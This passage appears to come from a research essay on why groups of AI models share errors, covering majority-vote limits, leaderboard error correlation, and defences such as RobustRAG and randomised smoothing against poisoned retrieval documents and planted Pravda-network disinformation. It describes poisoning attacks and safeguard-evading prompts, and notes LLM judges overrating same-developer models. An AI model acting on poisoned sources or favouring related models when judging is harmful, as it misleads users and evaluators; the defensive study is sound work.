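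The students made some of the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, so a shared background at one university doesn't explain the overlap.

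Shared errors made voting less effective, but it still helped. The two researchers later reported that a single program failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, the vote of three would have failed about once per million. Because no more than eight programs failed on the same input, a vote of all 27 would have been right on every input in the test.

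Proponents of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, criticized the experiment, arguing that its student programmers had worked without proper development standards, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

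Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs were more reliable than any for which the critics had published failure rates, and that the students had tested them before the acceptance tests. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. Counting identical faults cannot replace such a test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs. The study used a development method close to the one the critics favoured, and it also found that the programs did not fail independently.

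The reply is convincing on the statistical question. The objection about size is stronger, though UCLA's programs were also small by industrial standards, and Knight and Leveson had written that their result might not extend to other programs. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. This objection matters more for AI agents than it did for the interceptor. Knight and Leveson argued that a system that produces no output has failed too. But under plurality voting, as in the factory example, a correct minority can still win when the wrong answers differ.

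A later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), found clear evidence that using multiple versions of a program improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently when software must almost never fail. The method stayed rare mainly because of its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new interest in it now that language models can write additional versions cheaply.

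### Choosing which models should vote

If correlation limits what a group can achieve, the choice of members matters as much as their number. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, studied this choice for language models that judge statements true or false. In their model, each agent has a hidden score on each question:

Z = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ.

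*U* represents how easy the question is and is the same for every agent. Each agent has its own ξ. Both come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' hidden scores. An agent errs when its score falls below a threshold, which the researchers set so that the agent is right with probability α. If Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw from the bell curve falls below *x*, the threshold is Φ⁻¹(1 − α).

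Once *U* is fixed, the agents err independently, all with the same probability. In a very large group the majority is wrong whenever that probability exceeds one half, and this happens when *U* is below the threshold divided by √ρ. The group's error rate therefore approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

which is above zero for any positive ρ. Take agents that are right 70 per cent of the time, with ρ = 0.5. Φ⁻¹(0.3) is −0.524, dividing by 0.707 gives −0.742, and Φ(−0.742) is 0.229. However many agents vote, the group is wrong 22.9 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for one agent. If ρ were 0.1, the limit would be about 5 per cent. Turkmen and colleagues prove that these limits hold even for the best possible way of combining the votes, so a cleverer aggregation rule can't get around them.

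The hidden correlation ρ differs from the correlation *r* between right and wrong votes. In the worked case, ρ = 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of only about 0.32. The common-cause group had a higher *r*, 0.58, but a lower error limit, 20 per cent, so this is another case where the more correlated group does better. The bell-curve model seems to describe real models fairly well, at least on one test. Turkmen and colleagues fitted it to pairs among 12 language models answering medical questions, and it closely predicted how often larger numbers of them would be wrong together.

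The most accurate models would form the best group of a given size if their errors were independent, but when errors are correlated, including less accurate models can improve the group. For example, if three models from one developer are each right 80 per cent of the time and always err together, their majority is also right 80 per cent of the time. Replacing two of them with models that are right only 75 per cent of the time but err independently raises the majority's accuracy to 86 per cent.

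In the medical test, models from the same developer had hidden correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, compared with roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different developers. When models were ranked by accuracy alone, the top four were all from OpenAI. Turkmen and colleagues instead added, at each step, the model whose answer gave the most new information about the truth beyond the answers of those already chosen. In one run, this method selected two OpenAI models, then one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, although the Google model was right only 72.9 per cent of the time.

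Groups of five chosen this way did slightly better, with errors on 16.3 per cent of statements, against 17.0 per cent for the five most accurate models. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, was wrong on 16.9 per cent in the same run, so the five most accurate models together did about as well as the best one alone. On a broader set of exam questions, groups of six chosen with the new method were wrong 14.1 per cent of the time, against 14.9 per cent for the six most accurate models.

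A method that rewarded accuracy but penalised any overlap in answers did worse. It soon added models that were right only 66 or 67 per cent of the time, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3 per cent. Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so penalising all agreement excludes good models along with redundant ones.

Groups of all 12 models were less accurate than groups of five, but this isn't good evidence for the theoretical limit. The combining rule needed examples of every possible pattern of votes, but 12 models can produce 4,096 patterns, and many of them rarely or never appeared in the data.

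The limit applies to rules that use only the votes. A rule that also uses the agents' reasoning has more information. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the step where the agents' reasoning diverges and uses another model to judge which branch has better support, regardless of how many agents chose it. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the system chose the right answer 65 per cent of the time, while a majority vote always fails on such problems. Across four reasoning benchmarks, it beat majority voting by about 3 points on average. However, reasoning alone can't settle the helmet recall, and if all seven agents have believed the same false page, the system has no correct answer to choose from.

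## How similar are the mistakes of current AI models?

Turkmen and colleagues measured shared errors among 12 models on medical questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors among hundreds of models, using answers from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Stanford University's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

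Kim and colleagues took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. Helm's questions have four options, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would match one time in three, but the average pair matched 60 per cent of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers chance agreement to about 13 per cent, and the average pair matched 42 per cent of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of the pairs on Helm matched more often than expected by chance.

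Suppose three models vote on a four-option question, and only one is right. A false answer wins 2–1 if the two wrong models choose the same option; otherwise the vote is a three-way tie. At the average rate at which wrong models match on Helm, a false answer would win about 60 per cent of such votes, compared with 33 per cent if the models picked their wrong answers at random.

Models may choose the same wrong answers for reasons other than shared training. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting, so even agents with nothing in common would make the same mistakes more often than random guessers. Shared mistakes affect the outcome of a vote in the same way whatever their cause.

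### What makes two models err alike

Kim and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of one feature while holding others fixed, to find which pairs of models agreed most on errors. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models, compared with 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

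Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, which were about 22 per cent of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. If a network had one agent running each model, the second agent's vote would add little information to the first.

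Replacing weak models in a group with more accurate ones reduces mistakes but makes the remaining ones more alike. The questions may explain some of this similarity. Accurate models fail mostly on hard questions, which may have more tempting wrong options. Errors in the answer key would also make models' mistakes look more alike, since models that know the right answer would all choose it and all be marked wrong.

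Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel's measure adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives to each option. The adjustment removes agreement that high accuracy alone would produce, but models could still agree because a wrong option is tempting or the answer key is wrong.

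Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared their ratings with human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how similar the models' errors are, because when the human misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly deviates from the human rating in the same direction.

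Shared mistakes also matter when one model grades another. Suppose a judge is right on 80 per cent of four-option questions and marks another model's answers correct whenever they match its own. The other model is right on 60 per cent. If both are wrong on 18 per cent of the questions and give the same answer on 60 per cent of those, the judge wrongly accepts almost 11 per cent of the model's answers and wrongly rejects only 2 per cent, so the model appears to be right about 69 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

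### Polling five open models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether voting improves accuracy when the answers aren't checked. They used five models that anyone can download and run: one from Google's Gemma series, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss series and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. The test had 335 questions with two possible answers each: 100 on facts, 100 on whether an everyday scenario makes sense, 100 asking for forecasts of events after the models' training, and 35 from an expert-level test called Humanity's Last Exam. They collected 25 answers from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and another 25 at 1.0. For the mixed group, they pooled all 125 answers collected at 1.0.

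One study compared a majority vote with four other rules for combining answers. One took the most confident answer, one weighted votes by confidence, and one weighted each vote by how popular the model predicted its answer would be. The fourth, the "surprisingly popular" rule, chose an answer that got more support than the voters predicted. None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer.

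The factual questions show most clearly how little repeated sampling added:

| Model, at temperature 1.0 | Single answer | Majority of 25 | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% |

The majority of gpt-oss-120B's 25 answers was right about as often as a single answer. If the model had made its mistakes independently, the majority would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The model almost always repeated its mistakes, as one would expect if it had a fixed wrong belief about some questions. With 100 questions, each majority's accuracy is uncertain by 7 to 10 percentage points either way. The experiment therefore rules out the large gains that independence would bring, but it could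 easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

The other question sets are weaker evidence about shared errors. Single answers were right about half the time on the forecasts and between 10 and 28 per cent of the time on Humanity's Last Exam. At those levels, Condorcet's theorem predicts no gain from voting even among independent voters, so the results would look much the same if the models' errors were unrelated.

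On the common-sense questions, taking a majority vote among 25 answers seemed to lower accuracy by 23 to 24 percentage points compared with a single answer, for three of the four models with reported results. A drop that large requires many close votes in which the correct answer narrowly loses. Close votes should often flip when the models answer again, yet the most common answer changed in only 1.5 per cent of cases between the two temperatures. These results are hard to reconcile, and part of the drop may come from how the researchers recorded the answers.

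Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested models on a set of mathematics problems, which provides better evidence of shared errors. On 53 per cent of the problems that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. The problems were not multiple choice, so random guessing would almost never produce such a match.

The researchers released these figures in February 2026 and presented the work in July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under a new title, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (announcement shared by Stanford AI Lab, 2026). The conference summary keeps the main conclusion and suggests treating agreement among models as a possible warning that a question needs checking.

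### Why looking for a surprising answer failed

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy published the "surprisingly popular" rule, designed for cases where most people are wrong but a minority knows the truth. Each voter answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The rule picks the answer that got more votes than the voters predicted on average.

The usual example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people have heard more about Philadelphia. Suppose 80 per cent of voters say yes and expect 95 per cent of the group to agree with them. The other 20 per cent know the answer is no, but they expect 80 per cent to say yes because they know most people get this wrong. The average prediction is then 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80, or 92 per cent. Only 80 per cent say yes, so "yes" is less popular than expected and the rule correctly selects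 "no".

This works because the people who know the capital also know about the common mistake. The seven agents judging the helmet may include no one who knows both the right answer and the mistake. If all seven believed the same false page, they would all vote "recalled". If they predicted on average that 95 per cent of the group would vote that way, "recalled" would be surprisingly popular, and the rule would select the false answer.

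Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that groups of language models rarely contain a minority that answers correctly and predicts the majority's mistake. The models were much better at predicting what other models would answer than at judging whether their own answers were right. Their stated confidence was also too closely tied to how much agreement they predicted from other models, which helps explain why weighting votes by confidence didn't work.

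On Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 per cent of the time. This is little evidence that the surprisingly popular rule points away from the truth, because the models were wrong on most of these questions and reversing almost any rule based on their votes would have scored well. According to an appendix to the paper, the rule brought large gains on this exam, which contradicts the main text. The single-model results support the main text, since the rule was right on 8 to 29 per cent of the questions, about the same as a majority vote.

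### Agreement on meaningless questions

Models might share errors because they learned the same false facts. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models also agree when no facts are involved. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each string to the models and told them to choose A, B, C or D, although no choice was correct.

Several pairs of models still gave correlated answers, the highest at 0.35, and the pattern was similar at temperatures of 0 and 1. The measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for chance agreement, so a shared preference for one letter can't explain the correlation. The models must have reacted similarly to particular strings, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in them.

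The researchers attribute this to similar habits the models acquired in training. The experiment shows that shared knowledge can't explain all agreement between models, but not how much these habits contribute to errors on real questions, where models have facts to draw on. The 0.35 figure was also the highest, and typical figures were lower.

### Newer models on Colombian law

Many of the models in these studies are small or old. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including several much stronger ones such as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access.

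A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5 per cent, and three other models also beat the vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help. That holds for someone who already knows which model is strongest. Someone picking a model at random could expect only 74.6 per cent, the average of the 15, which is nearly ten points below the vote.

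Shared errors limited the gain considerably. If 15 models with that average accuracy had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but fifteen agents guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct answer on 98.7 per cent. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know almost everything and that voting fails to extract it. A right answer somewhere in the group may be a lucky guess, and the votes can't be used to distinguish it from knowledge.

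The number of correct votes better indicates what a smarter rule could recover. The majority answer was wrong on about 48 questions. At most three of the 15 models were right on 27 of these, and at least four were right on the other 21 or so. Some of the hardest questions were poor tests of legal knowledge. Of the ten that the fewest models answered correctly, two depended on a document missing from the prompt, one concerned a court ruling from after the models' training, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself.

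Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model from its own developer. Turkmen and colleagues, by contrast, found stronger correlations between models from the same developer. But Manrique and colleagues counted agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so their result provides little evidence about whether sharing a developer makes models' errors more alike.

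Models also share errors on a test that leaves less room for lucky guesses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine leading models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with labels from 100 people per pair. The nine models carried about as much information as two independent voters. Under the usual formula for the effective number of agents, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. A panel from seven families is about as diverse as a developer could easily assemble, so adding more brands alone is unlikely to make the panel much more independent.

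### Where voting does help

Other studies report clear gains from voting, sometimes on questions that look very similar. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that repeated sampling typically improves results by 5 to 20 per cent on mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. In experiments by Yang and colleagues with small models, voting over samples raised accuracy from 74.2 to 80.8 per cent on school mathematics, but on competition mathematics it raised accuracy only from 11.7 per cent for a single attempt to 12.5 per cent.

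Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the successes in mathematics to external checkers. This can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM-540B improved on school mathematics through vote counts alone.

The gains extend beyond calculation. *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?* (2026) divided MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, into questions that mainly require reasoning and questions that mainly require remembering facts. Voting over repeated samples helped on both, and brought OpenAI's GPT-4o to 89 per cent on the full set. Yang and colleagues also found a gain on MMLU, from 61.6 to 68.3 per cent.

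A likely reason for the difference is that these models, like PaLM-540B, reasoned before they answered, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues told theirs to answer with only "yes" or "no". When a model writes out its reasoning, one attempt may include a useful fact that another omits, and an arithmetic error in one may not recur in the next. A proper test of this explanation would run both kinds of prompt on the same models and questions.

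Mixed groups can also correct errors that each model makes consistently, if the models err in different directions. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate people's weight, the mass of small objects and the price of products from photographs. In one example, GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2 model guessed a person's weight too low, and Meta's Llama 3.2 guessed it too high. The median was closer to the truth than any single model's estimate.

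Overall, the median of the three models' answers beat 68 per cent of individual guesses. Talebirad and colleagues also sampled each model 15 times at each of five temperatures on the weight and mass tasks, and found no significant benefit from the extra variation. This agrees with Fortuna and Bertalanič's results on rough numerical estimates.

The Colombian group had fewer opportunities to cancel out errors, because when several models choose the same wrong answer to a four-option question, there is no opposite error to offset it. The models' accuracy also ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 per cent, and an equal vote gave the weakest model as much influence as the strongest.

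### Finding a correct minority

Yang and colleagues' reasoning audit can rescue a correct answer that was outvoted. It first splits each agent's written reasoning into short steps and merges steps that mean the same thing. This produces a tree that branches wherever the agents took different routes. At each branch, the auditing model receives the steps the agents had in common and the next few steps on each side, then checks the arithmetic, facts, logic and any unstated assumptions.

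Comparing only the point where agents disagree seems to help. A model acting as a general judge did no better on average than a majority vote in three of the four multi-agent systems that Yang and colleagues tested, whereas the audit beat the vote in all four. On competition problems where the majority was wrong but some agent was right, the audit chose the correct answer 82 per cent of the time, a higher share than on school mathematics. Overall accuracy on the competition problems remained between 21 and 25 per cent, because on most of them no agent had produced a correct answer.

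Yang and colleagues warn that the auditor may also prefer the branch with more supporters even when its reasoning is weaker. They trained their auditor on pairs of correct and incorrect branches in which the number of supporters was a poor guide to which branch was right. Because this training used known correct answers, it gave the auditor information that the votes did not contain. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had listed this, along with search tools and models trained on separate data, as a way to escape the limits of polling.

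Formal rules can sometimes replace the auditing model. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* describes a program for questions about cause and effect, some of which have several valid answers. Correct votes can split among those answers, letting an invalid one win. The program instead scores each line of reasoning against established mathematical conditions for drawing causal conclusions and picks the highest-scoring answer, regardless of how common it is. This works only when fixed rules can check the reasoning.

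## What protects a group when its sources are false?

A developer can keep one false page from reaching every agent in a group by giving each agent a different source. The agents answer without seeing one another's answers, and the group combines the answers afterwards.

Suppose ten agents judge the helmet recall, each from a different document, and vote 7–3 for "not recalled". An attacker who rewrites one document can change only the vote of the agent that reads it. At worst, that agent switches to the losing side, which cuts the lead by two votes, to 6–4. A second rewritten document can produce a 5–5 tie, and a third can reverse the result. The group is therefore certain to withstand one rewritten document, but not two.

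The same reasoning works for any number of sources and answers. If the leading answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, an attacker who poisons *k* sources leaves the leader with at least *a* − *k* votes and no rival with more than *b* + *k*. The leader is certain to win if

a − b > 2k.

Unlike Condorcet's theorem, this guarantee doesn't require voters to be independent or usually right, and it holds however convincing the false documents are. It does require that each source reaches only one agent and that the other agents answer as they would have anyway. The guarantee is exact only if a developer also removes the randomness from the agents' answers.

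The guarantee also holds when no one knows whether an attacker has already tampered with the documents. If the vote is 7–3 and at most one document is poisoned, restoring the original would make the vote 6–4 at worst, so the untouched documents would have produced the same winner.

A group reaches the right answer more often than it does so with a lead large enough to guarantee that answer against poisoned documents. The table shows how often ten agents reach the right answer with a large enough lead to withstand a given number of poisoned documents. The agents answer yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes when their documents are genuine.

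| Poisoned documents to withstand | Each agent right 70% of the time | Each agent right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 99.8% |
| One | 65.0% | 98.7% |
| Two | 38.3% | 93.0% |
| Three | 14.9% | 73.6% |
| Four | 2.8% | 34.9% |

These figures are minimums. A group may survive a larger attack because some agents will disbelieve a false document or would have voted for the wrong answer anyway.

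### Training data and search results

Researchers used this argument to protect classifiers from poisoned training data before they applied it to documents. They divide the training examples into, say, 50 parts, train one classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. A false example falls into one part, so it can change only one vote. But each classifier learns from only 2 per cent of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. Large language models need so much text that dividing it this way is rarely practical. Ten agents running on one model therefore share any errors that model learned, even if they read ten different documents.

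*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) applies the argument to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the results to a language model along with the question. The paper introduced a defence called RobustRAG, which sorts the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer once from each group, and combines the answers. Counting identical replies is not enough when the answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha" are both correct names for the highest mountain.

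On the open web, an attacker usually adds new pages instead of rewriting existing ones. If the system keeps the top ten search results, each new page that ranks among them pushes out another, which has the same effect as rewriting the page that was removed. As with false identities, the voting rule does not limit how many of the attacker's pages reach the top ten.

Isolation also costs accuracy when every document is genuine. Some questions need facts from two documents, such as one naming the company that made the helmet and another listing that company's recalls. An agent that reads only one of them can't answer. Putting several passages in each group helps, but it leaves fewer votes:

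| How ten passages are divided | Chance that two particular passages share a group | Poisoned passages that a unanimous vote withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of one | 0 | 4 |
| Five groups of two | 1 in 9 | 2 |
| Two groups of five | 4 in 9 | 0 |

Some newer systems combine the documents before a model answers. *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves eight texts, draws several sets of three from them, and merges numerical representations of those sets into a single context for the answering model. In the default test, the experimenters poisoned one of the eight texts (20 per cent, rounded down). Of the 56 possible sets of three, 21 contain that text, so most are clean. With two poisoned texts, 36 of the 56 would contain at least one. Because the sets can overlap, one bad text can contaminate many of them, whereas it could contaminate only one group if the texts were divided into separate groups.

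*RAGSentinel* (2026) also selects a trusted context before the model answers. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) applies its defence earlier, when the system chooses which documents to retrieve.

### Adding noise to what agents hear

Randomised smoothing protects against small changes to any number of sources, whereas isolation protects against large changes to a few. The system asks an agent for an answer many times, adding new random noise to the input each time, and combines the answers. If one answer dominates, a small change to the original input can't alter the combined result, because the noisy versions of the original and changed inputs largely overlap.

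Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, applied this to agents that exchange numbers between 0 and 1 and try to converge on a common value. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ a lower bound on the probability of the agent's most common decision, and *p*₂ an upper bound on the probability of the next most common. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. The most common decision stays the same as long as the change in the agent's input is smaller than

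(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the numbers the agent receives. If σ is 0.1 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is about 0.128. The guarantee then covers one neighbour that misreports its number by 0.12, or four that each misreport by 0.06. It doesn't cover a neighbour that switches its answer from "not recalled" to "recalled", because that changes its number from 0 to 1.

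The theorem covers one agent's decision at one step. To extend it to a network, Hu, Dong and colleagues argue that lies and invented facts behave like noise, which repeated questioning averages out. That is plausible for a model that occasionally invents something, but a deliberate liar can give the same false number every time. Their system also uses a trimmed average of the agent's outputs, while the theorem concerns the agent's most common decision. If 60 per cent of the outputs are near 0.2 and 40 per cent are near 0.9, the average can fall between them, at a value the agent almost never gives.

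### When separate documents share an origin

Both methods keep an answer stable whether or not it is true, even if it is a mistake that most of the documents share. The guarantee for isolated agents fails when documents that look separate have copied the same origin. In the 7–3 vote for "not recalled", for example, four of the seven winning documents might copy the same press release. An attacker who altered the release before they copied it could change four votes and turn the result into 3–7. Splitting the documents by website does not prevent this. The system would have to group documents by origin, which requires knowing where each got its information.

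A publisher's reputation doesn't reveal this. In 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, traced how chatbots came to repeat a false claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. Britain's *Telegraph* and Australia's News.com.au, which NewsGuard scores 75 and 100 out of 100 for trustworthiness, had both carried the story. A system that gave each well-rated outlet a vote would have counted two votes for the false claim.

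Other publishers make copied material look like independent reporting on a large scale. The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and writes little or nothing of its own. The German broadcaster NDR found that 80 per cent of the sources for the network's German edition were Telegram channels, according to Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Ten agents could each read a different Pravda site and still get all their information from one Telegram post.

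### Does the same planted material reach several chatbots?

In March 2025 NewsGuard published an audit that tested ten chatbots on 15 false narratives the Pravda network had spread. According to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the chatbots repeated the narratives 33.55 per cent of the time, debunked them 48.22 per cent of the time and otherwise gave no response. Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn* reports that seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

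The material had clearly reached most of these chatbots, but the audit doesn't establish that it caused most of their errors. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to false Pravda articles, according to Digi24's *Cele mai populare chatbot-uri de inteligență artificială din lume sunt infectate*. About 151 repeated a false narrative, so at least 95 of those had no such link. In those cases, the chatbots may have learned the claim in training or found it elsewhere.

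Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much less alarming result in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, using four separate copies of each chatbot in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported disinformation and 34 (8 per cent) cited Pravda sites. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

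All 34 citations came from narrow prompts, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda mainly because of data voids, which are topics with little reliable information. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

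The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), NewsGuard's regular monitor uses neutral questions, questions that assume the falsehood is true, and malicious prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Its rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use. The 5 per cent figure is no better as a general rate, because the 416 answers came from only 13 prompts.

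Timing may matter too. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, before many corrections have appeared for chatbots to cite, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. A network of agents that has to decide quickly about a new claim also has few corrections to draw on.

Manipulators can also fill a data void on purpose, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. With or without manipulation, a void is bad for a group that relies on isolation, because there may not be ten independent documents to hand out.

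NewsGuard's later audits use different claims, so their rates aren't strictly comparable. Ten chatbots repeated false claims 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent in August 2025, according to *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The winter edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28 per cent for 11 chatbots tested on ten claims in January 2026. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May 2026, but its public summary gives no rate.

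Chatbots did better in a test without malicious prompts. In mid-July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with internet access on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. For each narrative, they asked every chatbot one neutral question and one that assumed the narrative was true. On average the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

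NPR counted muddled answers as failures, which Google disputed because many of them included useful context and links. The report also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones sparse, which supports the idea of data voids. In NDR's own check, chatbots cited the Pravda network in only two of 30 queries.

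The result of a vote among the chatbots would depend on whether they fail on the same narratives, which these average rates don't measure. To settle this, researchers would need to publish each chatbot's answer to each question.

*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), audited six chatbots on emerging news and found that they depended on distinct information ecosystems. A group of different products may therefore read a wider range of sources than copies of one product would.

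### True statements and unsupported beliefs

A source can mislead even if everything in it is true. Reports of delayed flights and crowded terminals may all be true, but they don't establish that the airport has closed. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents draw such conclusions from selected evidence.

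Researchers took 1,090 rumours from six events discussed on Twitter, including the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney. For each rumour, they gave agents a feed of posts whose factual statements matched the source records. The selection favoured the rumour, but no post presented it as an established fact. Each agent first reported what it concluded from the feed and how confident it was. Then the researchers revealed the rumour and asked whether the feed supported it. They tested each rumour five times with each of 14 models.

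Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65 per cent of the time. In the Sydney case, agents took a count of 13 people to mean 13 hostages, which the posts hadn't established. Some rumours were false and others only unverified, so agents that accepted one lacked evidence for it but weren't necessarily wrong.

Combining the agents' answers did little to correct this. A majority vote of five agents accepted between 59.6 and 75.0 per cent of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When another model judged each rumour after reading the original feed and all five reports, it accepted between 57.7 and 69.5 per cent. All five agents had read the same feed, so this tested aggregation without isolation. Many of the models were small or several generations old, and stronger ones might accept fewer rumours.

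Having agents each read a single post and then vote might stop them from connecting posts that don't belong together, but it would also stop them from making valid connections. Hu, He and colleagues didn't test this approach. When they built similar feeds around true claims, a classifier found a post that directly established the claim in only 38.8 per cent of them. Agents that each read one post would have trouble confirming many of the others. Removing one bad post may not be enough either. In a separate test on 223 misleading feeds, removing the most influential post changed a model's verdict from true to false in 15.5 per cent of the feeds on average, compared with 4.8 per cent when the researchers removed another post at random.

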